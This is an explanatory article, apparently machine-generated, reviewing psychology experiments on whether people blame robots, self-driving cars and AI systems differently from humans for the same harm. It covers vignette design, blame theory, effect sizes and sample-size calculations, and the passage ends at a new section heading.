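# Do people judge machine wrongdoing by the same standards as human wrongdoing?

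## What a moral double standard is, and how blame works

A moral double standard means judging two agents differently for the same act, with the same result and the same knowledge, because they are different kinds of agent. Psychologists have long studied how people judge friends and strangers differently, or members of their own group and a rival one. More recently they have compared judgments of people with judgments of robots, self-driving cars and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of this work uses vignettes, short invented stories that participants judge. Some participants read a story about a person's action, and others read the same story with a machine in the person's place.

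*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) uses a typical story. A farming company leaves its potato fields to Jarvis, who tries a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Some participants read that Jarvis was an employee, others that Jarvis was a robot with AI that could make its own decisions, and a third group read about a subcontracting company. The story also varied in whether Jarvis knew of the side effect and in what happened next. In half the versions the season was dry and many people in the area fell seriously ill, while in the other half heavy rain diluted the chemical and nobody became ill.

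Researchers can ask readers of this story whether using the fertiliser was wrong, whether it should have been allowed, whether Jarvis caused the illness, and how much blame or punishment Jarvis deserves. Readers may judge the employee and the robot the same way on one of these questions and differently on another.

### Five judgments of one event

Wrongness is how bad people think an action is, whatever they think of the one who did it. If Jarvis knew about the side effect, spreading the fertiliser was wrong when it happened, and later rain does not change that.

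Permissibility is whether a norm allows an action, and people usually consider it before anyone has acted. They do not seem to treat it as simply the opposite of wrongness. *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field (Malle, 2021), reports how people responded to a sacrificial dilemma, a story in which killing one person would save several, here by switching a runaway train to another track. In one group, 65% said that switching was permissible. In a separate group, 49% said it was morally wrong, compared with the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible".

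Causal responsibility is the extent to which a party caused an outcome, regardless of fault. Jarvis is causally responsible for the polluted water even if the manufacturer hid the side effect from everyone.

Blame is moral criticism of an agent for its part in an event. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes it from judgments of wrongness because blame is directed at the agent rather than the action, and because it needs grounds. People can call an action "just wrong" without giving a reason, but anyone who blames an agent must be able to point to something the agent knew, wanted or neglected. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the same theory, argues that blame needs grounds because blaming can harm the critic and the community as well as the wrongdoer.

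Punishment is a sanction that people recommend or impose. It usually follows blame, but it can differ from related judgments, such as those about responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could punish, at a cost to themselves, people who had behaved selfishly after taking advice. They punished about equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human, but their ratings of responsibility differed.

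Malle and colleagues leave the word "responsibility" out of their theory because researchers have used it to mean causation, duty, intention and blame. A finding of "more responsibility" for a machine could therefore mean any of these.

### The Path Model of Blame

Malle and colleagues' Path Model of Blame describes how people get from a bad event to a judgment of an agent. It begins when someone notices that an event, such as the water pollution in the story, has broken a norm. People notice this quickly, without needing to work out what anyone thought or intended.

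They then look for an agent who caused the event. If the pollution had seeped up naturally, they might be angry or worried, but they would have nobody to blame. The agent must also be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people do not blame infants. A participant who thinks the robot lacks this ability too may stop here and look for a human responsible for what it did.

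Once people have identified an agent, they consider whether it acted intentionally. If it did, they consider its reasons. A good reason, such as self-defence, can reduce blame to almost nothing, and a selfish or vengeful one increases it. If it did not, they consider whether the agent had a duty to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so, which includes being able to foresee the harm. Blame for an accident requires both the duty and the ability. An employee who did not know about the fertiliser still had a field manager's duty to find out, and probably could have read the label. The robot in the story has the same job, but readers may be less sure what it could have found out.

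People follow this order by default but skip steps when they already know or assume the answer. Malle and colleagues note that a role or group membership can supply the answer to a step in advance. Someone who assumes that machines never intend anything would go straight to the questions of duty and capacity.

Two kinds of experiment support the sequence. In the first, participants who could ask anything about a bad event asked mostly about causes. Once they knew that an agent had caused it, they asked mostly about intention, and once they knew that the act was intentional, they asked mostly about reasons. Participants showed the same preferences when they had two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information offered. In the second kind, participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. They revised their blame more slowly when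 they next learned his reason for breaking it, which moved them to the branch for intentional acts, than when they learned whether he could have prevented it.

These tests come mainly from the researchers who developed the model, and the model has critics. Mark Alicke's rival account, which Malle reviews, reverses part of the order, with people reacting to the event first and then interpreting causes and intentions in whatever way confirms their reaction. Malle considers the evidence for this mostly indirect. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the 2014 paper, Barbara Spellman and a co-author argued that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other, with people going back and forth between them. The model's list of ingredients has held up better than any strict order. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the list to harms involving generative AI and found that causation,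 duty and capacity reliably predicted how 199 mock jurors ranked the fault of the victim, the user and the company deploying the system. About a third of the jurors also assigned some fault to the AI itself.

### How much outcomes count

The Path Model identifies the ingredients of blame but doesn't specify how heavily a bad outcome weighs. The usual reference on that point is Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008), which starts from two drunk drivers who lose control on the same snowy day. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while Peter hits a girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet few people would want to give them the same sentence.

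To measure this, Cushman wrote stories that varied three facts independently. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn his hand, whether she believes the heat will reach it, and whether he is burned or happens to let go. Separate groups of 160 volunteers on a Harvard website answered one question each on a seven-point scale. The table gives the percentage of the variability in the answers that each fact explained.

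| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Judgments of wrongness thus depended almost entirely on Jenny's state of mind. Blame and punishment also depended mostly on her state of mind, but the burn itself increased both considerably.

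In a further experiment, the partner always ended up burned, but in some versions he let go of Jenny's piece and burned himself on another. When Jenny had tried to hurt him in those versions, participants blamed her less than they had when nobody was hurt. Whether Jenny caused the burn now explained 56% of the variability in blame but only 6% in wrongness. Cushman concluded that two processes compete. In one, people start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, while in the other they start from the action and examine the mind behind it. If that is right, another possible cause can reduce the blame even for an agent with bad intentions, and a machine's maker, owner and user are all possible causes of what it does.

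*Mental states*, a recent review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), still describes judgments of wrongness as based largely on mental states, and blame and punishment as more affected by outcomes than wrongness is. But the explanation has changed. Kneer and Machery (2019), whose work the review discusses, found that people infer more carelessness from worse results, so part of the apparent effect of luck comes from perceived negligence. The outcome still has some direct effect, mainly on punishment. Malle adds that luck had similar, modest effects on wrongness and blame in Kneer and Machery's data, which makes the difference between the two less certain than Cushman's figures suggest.

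The weight people give to mental states also varies between cultures. In the four studies of *Moral mentalist or behavioralist*, with 1,339 participants, Chinese participants were more likely than Euro-Americans to think that moral judgments should depend on outcomes regardless of intent, and to judge accidental harm more harshly than harmful intent.

### What kind of mind people see

A story can easily stipulate what Jenny believes and wants, but whether readers accept that a machine has beliefs and desires depends on the sort of mind they see in it. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports on 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey concerned one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such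 as which character the respondent liked more.

The ratings of eighteen capacities fell along two dimensions. Perceived agency is how capable people think an entity is of planning, choosing and controlling itself. Perceived experience is how capable they think it is of feeling things such as hunger, fear or pleasure. The two can differ widely for the same entity. For example, respondents gave God a great deal of agency but little experience.

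Agency and experience also correlated with different moral judgments. How much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. People often apply these figures to machines, but they should do so cautiously. Kismet was the only machine among the thirteen characters. "Morality" was also one of the seven capacities that made up the agency dimension, so part of the correlation between agency and punishment was built in.

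In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 US participants to rate the agency and experience of fourteen AI systems and twelve other entities. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agency ratings for the AIs ranged from 22 for a robot puppy to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. An adult human scored 94. Average experience ratings were between 5 and 17 for the AIs and 97 for the adult human. The researchers also combined ratings of how wrong it would be for each entity to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving had the highest combined score among the AIs at 55, well above Cicero. Perceived agency predicted this score less strongly for AIs than for the other entities, and among the AIs perceived experience predicted it about as well as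 agency did. We therefore shouldn't expect blame to rise by a fixed amount when a machine appears to have more agency. The systems tested predate the AI agents of 2026.

*The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) also linked experience to concern for an entity. It found that perceived sentience was the strongest correlate of moral standing in all six countries studied, including Brazil and the Philippines.

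### Different facts or a different rule

Suppose participants blame the employee more than the robot, although both versions of the story say that Jarvis knew. They may be applying the same rule to different perceived facts: they doubt that the robot really knew, or think it intended the harm less, and would excuse a person about whom they had the same doubts. Or they may see the same knowledge and intent in both agents but give them different weight when assigning blame. Both cases are double standards in the loose sense, because the story gave the two agents the same act, result and knowledge, but only the second is a double standard in the strict sense.

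The difference can be written out. Let H be the rule people use to turn perceived facts into blame for a human, and M the rule they use for a machine. Let h and m be the facts they perceive in each case. Then

H(h) − M(m) = [H(h) − H(m)] + [H(m) − M(m)]

The first bracket is the part of the gap that comes from different inputs, and the second is the part that comes from a different rule. Suppose blame for a human equals perceived intent on a ten-point scale. If readers see an intent of 8 in the employee and 5 in the robot and use the same rule for both, the gap of 3 comes entirely from the inputs. If they see 8 in both but give the robot's intent half weight, the gap of 4 comes entirely from the rule. If they see 8 in the employee and 4 in the robot but give the robot's intent double weight, both receive a blame score of 8, even though readers are applying a double standard.

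Researchers therefore need to measure more than verdicts. Stuart and Kneer also asked participants whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it, to find the source of any difference in blame. The type of agent made no overall difference to judgments of wrongness, while knowledge made a large one. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) studied the rule itself. Their participants read stories about "Alice", a person or a machine, and rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong her actions were. In an equation fitted to the ratings, harm had more weight when Alice was a machine and intent had more weight when she was human, which suggests that people apply a different rule to machines. This evidence isn't conclusive, because participants may mean less by a rating of 4 out of 5 for a machine's intent than by the same rating for a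 person's. A difference in inputs would then look like a difference in rules.

Both patterns also occur between groups of people. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which participants given identical information attributed more intention to political or racial outsiders, which is a difference in inputs. In another study, from 2019, strong partisans who learned that a violation was accidental or had a good reason lowered their blame less when the wrongdoer was from the other side. That looks like a different rule, unless the partisans did not believe the excuse.

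People may hold a robot to a lower duty of care because the company gave it a narrower job. This is not a double standard if they would hold a person with the same job to the same duty, but it is one if they lower the duty only because it is a robot.

### How to read an effect size

Studies of this kind usually report the gap between human and machine as a standardised effect size, written d or g. The effect size d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If participants give the employee an average blame of 5.0 and the robot 4.2, with a standard deviation of 1.6, then d = 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. The version called g includes a small correction for small samples. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

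Even with a large effect, the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen reader of the human version gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the machine version 56% of the time at d = 0.2, 64% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8. With no effect, it would be 50%.

The sign of an effect depends on which average the researchers subtracted from which, so a negative value can mean more blame for the machine in one paper and less in another. An average near zero can also combine stories in which the machine is blamed more with stories in which it is blamed less. Small effects require larger samples. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference, an experiment needs about 64 people per group at d = 0.5 and nearly 400 at d = 0.2. A finding of "no difference" between human and machine from a study with 50 readers per version is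 therefore weak evidence that people judge the two alike.

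## Setting up a fair comparison between a human and a machine

A fair comparison changes only whether the agent is a human or a machine. The action, the result, the available alternatives and the information the agent has stay the same in both versions of the vignette, and researchers randomly assign each participant to read one version. Keeping everything else the same is difficult, and small differences between the versions help to explain why some experiments find that people blame machines less than humans and others find the opposite.

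### Writing a matched pair

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) includes the full text of its stories. In the human version, Hank is driving on a mountain road at the speed limit when he rounds a bend and sees a man walking in his lane. He brakes, but the brakes fail. He could swerve into the empty lane without hurting anyone, but he stays in his lane and kills the man. In the machine version, a "robocar" senses the man, brakes, could swerve and stays in its lane. Both versions state what would happen if the driver changed lanes or stayed, so readers have no reason to assume that the machine failed to detect the empty lane.

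Even this pair isn't perfectly matched. The text calls the robocar "state-of-the-art" but doesn't describe Hank's driving. Hank is also alone in his car, while the robocar carries a passenger whom people might partly blame. A stricter pair would describe both drivers as equally skilled, or leave skill out, and would give both cars the same number of passengers. *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) came closer by comparing a self-driving car with a taxi that had a driver but no passengers.

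Random assignment spreads differences between participants, such as distrust of technology or experience of a serious crash, roughly evenly across the versions. If average blame then differs by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the versions. Researchers usually show each person only one version, human or machine, because someone who reads both can guess the purpose of the study and may give matching ratings to look consistent. People who quit halfway can upset the balance, especially if one version puts off more readers than the other, so researchers should report how many left each group.

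One story is rarely enough for a fair comparison. Stojilović and colleagues describe a 2021 study with several driving stories, in which participants blamed the automated car more than the human driver in every accident except one. In that story, a car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of the bus. The researchers suggested that only a human driver could be expected to realise people might be there. An experiment that used only the bus story would have led to the opposite conclusion.

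### Three designs

A matched pair can describe one agent or several, and the choice determines what the results can show.

| Design | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | Whether people judge a human and a machine differently for the same act | Readers may still think of the machine's maker |
| Two agents who both err | Whether blame for an agent depends on who else made a mistake | The two agents may have had different jobs |
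| A supervisor with a subordinate | How people divide blame between those who act and those who oversee | Supervising a machine may involve more control than supervising a person |

The last two designs also need versions in which every agent is human. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a pattern comes from the machine or from the way the work is divided.

### When both drivers err

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck after neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver was killed. Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) studied crashes like this in five experiments between 2016 and 2019. Each car in their main stories had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the first. The primary driver failed to swerve away from a pedestrian, and the secondary driver failed to step in.

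In one experiment, 786 US participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read about one of four pairings. They rated both drivers on 100-point scales for blame and causal responsibility. The researchers combined the two ratings because these did not differ significantly. The 2018 version of the paper gives the averages for each pairing.

| Primary driver, then secondary driver | Rating of primary driver | Rating of secondary driver |
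|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 74 | 74 |
| Human, machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine, human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine, machine | 68 | 69 |

Each row compares two parties who played different parts in the same crash. In the second row, the human scored 25 points higher than the machine, but the human was driving and the machine was monitoring.

To look for a double standard, we have to compare a human and a machine in the same position with the same kind of partner. When the primary driver was human, participants gave a human monitor who failed to override a rating of 74 and a machine monitor that did the same 53, a gap of 21 points. When the primary driver was a machine, the gap was only 4 points. For primary drivers, the gap was 16 points with a human monitor and 10 with a machine monitor. Participants rated the machine lower in every position, but the gap was larger when the partner, who had also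 made a mistake, was human.

The all-human version also rules out the explanation that people move blame from the machine to its human supervisor. In Awad and Levine's experiment, human monitors scored 74 when they failed to correct another human and 73 when they failed to correct a machine, so the machine's rating fell without a matching rise in its supervisor's. That explanation might otherwise seem to follow from *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, in which Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reported in 2022 that people blame supervising drivers even for crashes that those drivers could not reasonably avoid.

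The size of the effect varied a great deal. Across these two-error crashes with human and machine drivers, the human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in each of the first two experiments. It was 4 points higher when the researchers turned the story into a sacrificial dilemma. When they presented the crash as a realistic news article and asked only about blame, the gap was 11 points among Mechanical Turk participants and less than 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The human was rated higher each time, but the result from the representative sample is the better guide to what the US public thinks.

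The gap did not appear when only one driver made a mistake. In those stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants gave the secondary driver 84 points when it was a machine monitoring a human and 87 when it was a human monitoring a machine. The researchers found no reliable effect of whether the driver was a human or a machine.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found a similar result outside shared driving. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the first two, participants blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed one, by about the same amount for humans and machines. In the third, more blame for one agent was associated with less blame for the other,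 whichever was the machine.

Meier and colleagues concluded that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see them as autonomous. Their results show that blame depended much more on the broken norm than on the kind of agent. But with about 210 participants per study on average, they could easily have missed a gap of a few points. In their stories, unlike Awad and Levine's, neither agent had the job of correcting the other. That may be why blame shifted equally in both directions in their third study, while in the shared cars mainly the machine's rating fell.

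### When one driver errs alone

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) removed the second driver and found the reverse. In the first study, 198 participants read six stories about crashes caused by either a human or an automated driver, in simple or complex situations. In the second, 317 participants read five stories, and some participants read about novel situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

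Participants blamed the automated driver more in both studies, although the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive. The reported test statistics imply a difference of roughly d = 0.3. The type of situation affected blame far more than the type of driver did. In the second study, average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

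Part of the conflict with Awad and Levine comes from the second driver. One of their experiments included cars with a single driver, and when that driver failed to swerve, the human and the machine both scored 76. When a human and a machine shared control and both erred, the machine scored 60 as the primary driver and 49 as the monitor, while the human scored between 70 and 73. Participants blamed the machine less because a human had also erred, but this doesn't explain why Franklin and colleagues found more blame for a lone machine when Awad and Levine found no difference.

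Perceived skill doesn't explain the extra blame for the automated car either. People often blame a skilled agent more for failing, but Franklin and colleagues' participants said they had expected a mistake slightly more from the machine than from the human, with average ratings of 5.35 and 5.02. They gave these ratings after reading about several crashes, which may have influenced their answers. In Awad and Levine's shared cars, participants rated the human and the machine as about equally competent.

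Missing information is a more plausible explanation for why people blame machines and humans differently. Stojilović and colleagues gave 2,647 participants a deliberately vague account of a collision at a busy intersection. At first, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the human taxi driver, with average ratings of 64.0 and 59.8 (d = 0.16). They then learned whether the driver had wanted the crash, intended it, could have foreseen it, was a capable driver and had tried to prevent it. After that, they blamed the two drivers about equally.

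This fits Awad and Levine's result for lone drivers, because their story left little for readers to fill in. Stojilović and colleagues' test is incomplete because it had no comparison group that rated the driver twice without learning anything new, so rating again may itself have narrowed the gap. Equal averages can also hide differences in how people use the facts. Learning that the driver had intended the crash raised blame by about 12 points for the human and 6 for the car.

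The choice of whom to rate may also affect the answer. Franklin and colleagues asked about the driver alone. Awad and Levine always asked about both a human and the car or its manufacturer, and even the passenger in a fully automated car that failed to swerve scored 33. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a set of experiments on blame for authorities and their subordinates, notes that people looking for someone to blame might blame the only target they are offered. Participants who can rate only the car may give it blame that they would otherwise give to the manufacturer. However, Stojilović and colleagues' participants also rated the driver first, both times, and the gap still disappeared once they had the facts. Missing information is therefore the more likely explanation, although an experiment that varied both the information and the choice of whom to rate would be a better test.

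### How many participants an experiment needs

The conflict over lone drivers also looks smaller once we allow for sample size. Suppose researchers want to detect the difference that Stojilović and colleagues found, d = 0.16. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This gives

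n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.0256 ≈ 613

The experiment needs about 613 people for the human version and 613 for the machine version, or 1,226 in all.

Franklin and colleagues' first study had about 99 people for each kind of driver. If the true difference was 0.16, a study of that size had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. The result would be significant only if the observed difference was about 0.28 or more, so any significant result would have overstated the true difference. Their figure of roughly 0.3 may be inflated for this reason. But they also combined several ratings from each person, which reduces random variation and makes the standardised effect larger for the same gap in points.

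Awad and Levine found no difference for lone drivers, but that result is also imprecise. Given their published intervals, participants' true ratings of the machine could have been about 4 points higher or lower than those of the human. All three sets of results are roughly compatible with a small tendency to blame lone automated drivers more than lone human drivers, especially when the facts are unclear.

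Researchers need many more people to show that a gap depends on the design. If the gap is 0.16 for lone drivers and zero for shared control, they would need about 1,225 people in each of four groups, or 4,900 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

### A supervisor and a subordinate

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, describes a 2025 study with 298 participants that used stories about a chain of three agents. A clinician recommends a mental health service to a patient, who uses it and harms herself a few hours later. In one version, the service is an AI assistant called BeBetter, developed by a company that Alex founded. In the other, it is a helpline where Ben answers the call and Alex is the founder and lead trainer. The study also varied how much empathy BeBetter or Ben showed.

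Participants blamed BeBetter and Ben about equally at every level of empathy. However, they blamed an uncaring Ben much more than Alex, while they did not blame an equally uncaring BeBetter significantly more than Alex.

A study with only the AI version would have found similar blame for the machine and its developer, but it would have missed that people divide blame differently between human colleagues. But Alex designs BeBetter and only trains Ben, so participants may have been responding to Alex's greater control over the machine. The equal blame for the two therapists is also weak evidence, because each of the six groups had only about 50 people. Experiments that swap the positions of the human and the AI, such as those in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), can help separate the effect of an agent's position from the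 effect of its being human or AI.

### Imagined and real partners

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can give a more precise average than any single experiment. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combines studies in which people dealt with a human partner or an artificial one that performed equally well. The artificial partners included robots, chatbots and virtual characters, and humans secretly operated some of them.

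In the twelve studies that measured responsibility, participants held artificial partners less responsible than human ones, with an average difference of g = −0.51 (95% interval from −0.72 to −0.30). The difference was larger, at −0.63, in the nine studies where participants imagined the interaction. In the three where they interacted with the partner in real time, it was −0.19 and not statistically significant.

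Vignettes may therefore exaggerate the gap. People may think about what a robot is when they read about one, and pay more attention to what it does when they work with it. But the evidence is weak. The interval for the real-time studies runs from −0.59 to 0.21, so it is consistent with either a substantial gap or no gap. All the imagined interactions were also studied online and all the real-time ones in laboratories, so Zhou and colleagues could not separate the effect of imagining an interaction from the effect of the setting.

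We also can't use the average to work out how much less people blame a machine, because Zhou and colleagues counted credit for good results and blame for bad ones as the same kind of response. If participants give a robot less credit for a success, that adds to the gap just as much as giving it less blame for a failure.

The participants were also the machine's partners. Someone who has just failed at a task with a robot has a personal interest in whose fault it was, unlike a juror or someone reading about a crash in the news. Zhou and colleagues excluded studies in which participants only observed, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that readers sometimes blame automated cars more. Because the studies they combined appeared between 2003 and 2024, they provide little evidence about how people react to the far more capable AI agents of 2026.

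### Skill, human controls and the choice of participants

Small differences in how a story describes an agent's skill can affect blame as much as whether the agent is a human or a machine. In Stojilović and colleagues' experiment, describing a driver as less capable raised blame by 4.6 points, slightly more than the initial 4.2-point gap between the self-driving car and the human. A story that describes the machine as advanced but doesn't mention the human's ability could create or hide a gap of this size.

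Matching the descriptions may not be enough, because participants also bring their own expectations. In *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, a 2026 meta-analysis of customer service research, Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues found that the perceived competence gap between automated and human agents disappeared for tasks that could embarrass customers or hurt their self-esteem. Researchers should therefore ask participants how competent they think each agent is before describing the harm. Awad and Levine asked before describing a crash in one experiment and afterwards in another, and the ratings given afterwards were lower for both humans and machines.

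A human comparison matters just as much when researchers ask about a team. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of people in the US, Japan and Germany, found that participants put substantial blame on a human–robot team in a military story. Blame for an all-human team did not differ significantly. Without that comparison, the first result might have suggested that people are unusually ready to blame teams that include robots.

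Few of these experiments compare countries, as this one does. All of Awad and Levine's participants lived in the US, and Franklin and colleagues recruited theirs online, including people from the UK. Stojilović and colleagues recruited from a wider range of countries, but all their participants spoke English, and the largest group, about a quarter, came from the UK.

Even within one country, the choice of participants can change the result. Awad and Levine's news article produced a gap about four times as large on Mechanical Turk as in the representative sample, although the story and the question were the same. The Mechanical Turk participants in their earlier experiments had a median age of 32 or 33, and more than half had a degree, compared with a median age of 49 and 30% with a degree in the representative sample. Differences between countries could be even larger, since cultures vary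 in how much weight they give to intentions. The military study with three countries suggests that people outside the US are also willing to blame teams that include robots, but participants rated each team as a whole, so we can't tell whether they would divide that blame in the same way.

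## Choosing the question: what the agent should do, how wrong the act was, how much blame it deserves

Researchers with a well-matched pair of stories must still choose whether to ask what the agent should do, what it is allowed to do, how wrong its act was or how much blame it deserves. Sacrificial dilemmas provide the best evidence that this choice affects the result, because several research groups have used almost the same story since 2015.

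### The runaway mine train

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first comparison of moral judgments about human and robot agents in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*. Participants read about four miners on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If it stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. It can be switched onto a side rail, where it will kill a miner working alone. Some participants read that a repairman is at the switch, and others that an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is. Scheutz and Malle later explained that they set the dilemma in a coal mine because people could imagine it more easily than the usual runaway trolley.

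The 2015 paper reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the repairman to sacrifice one miner to save the other four. They also considered the sacrifice more permissible for the robot, and far fewer called it wrong when the robot made it. They blamed the repairman much more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but they blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it alone as for diverting it.

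These results support two separate claims, one about norms and one about blame. People think a robot should be more willing than a human to kill one person to save several, and they blame a human who refrains less than a robot that does the same. Both claims needed further tests because the 316 participants were divided across two experiments, two agents and two decisions, so each group was small.

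### What later studies confirmed

The claim about blame has held up better. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reported three more studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and the reverse for humans. The results also suggested that people picture a mechanical robot when a story doesn't describe the robot. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared participants in the United States and Japan. The two groups differed somewhat in the norms they applied to robots and in how far they treated robots as moral agents, but both blamed robots more for failing to intervene. Their judgments of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot, or on what it did.

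The most extensive follow-up, *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), by Malle, Scheutz and five co-authors, reports thirteen studies. According to Chen and Xie's *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), its main result is that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in trolley-style dilemmas but blame humans less for choosing inaction. The 2015 difference in norms has therefore mostly disappeared, but the difference in blame for inaction remains.

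In *AI in the Sky*, a 2019 paper by Malle, Mager and Scheutz, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent has to decide whether to launch a strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. According to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and they blamed the artificial agents about equally for either decision. In the mine dilemma, by contrast, the human received more blame for acting.

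In a related experiment, reported in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), a human or a robot only gave advice. When the adviser recommended inaction, participants blamed the robot more than the human, with average ratings of 5.26 for the robot and 3.39 for the human (standardised effect 0.56, 95% interval 0.24 to 0.88). When the adviser recommended action, the ratings were 4.16 for the robot and 3.30 for the human (standardised effect 0.26, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.58).

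These results don't establish that inaction makes the difference. Only the effect for inaction is clearly above zero, but the two intervals overlap a great deal. The researchers tested the contrast directly with a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. The Bayes factor was 1.35 for the claim that participants blamed robots more for recommending inaction than for recommending action, which is almost no evidence either way. It was about 70 for the claim that they blamed robots more than humans for recommending inaction.

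### Four questions in the same experiment

Most comparisons between these questions also compare different participants, years or stories. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* by asking the same people four questions about the same behaviour. Their first experiment, with 195 undergraduates, used the standard trolley dilemma, in which an agent can save five people by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one. The agent was either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program", and it either operated the switch or did not. Participants answered each question on a 100-point scale. The effect sizes in the table are calculated from the published test statistics.

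| Question | Human | AI | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How moral was it? | 61.7 | 53.1 | 0.31 |
| How permissible was it? | 60.6 | 58.0 | 0.09 |
| How wrong was it? | 44.3 | 48.9 | 0.16 |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 31.6 | 44.0 | 0.47 |

Only the differences in morality and blame were statistically significant, and the difference in blame was nearly medium in size. A researcher who had asked only about permissibility or wrongness would have reported that people judge the two agents alike.

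However, all four differences were unfavorable to the AI, and the study had fewer than 100 people for each kind of agent, too few to show that any of the differences was zero. The gap was probably larger for blame than for wrongness, but people may still have seen a difference in wrongness.

In the second experiment, another 194 students read the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Their answers to the four questions did not differ significantly depending on whether the agent was a human or an AI. They rated pushing much more wrong than refraining, with averages of 65 and 39 (about d = 0.9), while diverting and refraining had received similar ratings in the trolley dilemma. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing someone provokes a strong emotional reaction that draws attention to the act, while people reading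 the less upsetting trolley dilemma can think about who is making the decision. They did not measure emotion or attention, and they describe this explanation as speculation.

Chen and Xie report that Chu and Liu (2023) found something different in footbridge-type dilemmas, where the agent uses the victim as a means of saving the others. Participants were more likely to say that a robot should make the sacrifice than that a human should. The difference in questions may explain part of the disagreement, since Chu and Liu asked what the agent should do, while the students rated an act that the agent had already performed or declined to perform.

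The third experiment gave 236 students both dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues describe its results as consistent with the first two experiments. In the trolley story, participants again judged the AI more harshly on one of the four questions, but this time the question was permissibility, not blame. The gap in permissibility grew from under 3 points to almost 9, while the gap in blame shrank from 12 points to less than 4. Half of the participants had read the footbridge dilemma first, which may have changed how they read the trolley story.

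A study with four outcome measures is more likely to find a difference by chance than a study with one. If no real differences existed and the four answers were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. People's answers to these questions are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but researchers should still say before collecting data which question will decide the result.

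### Do people excuse a human's reluctance to kill?

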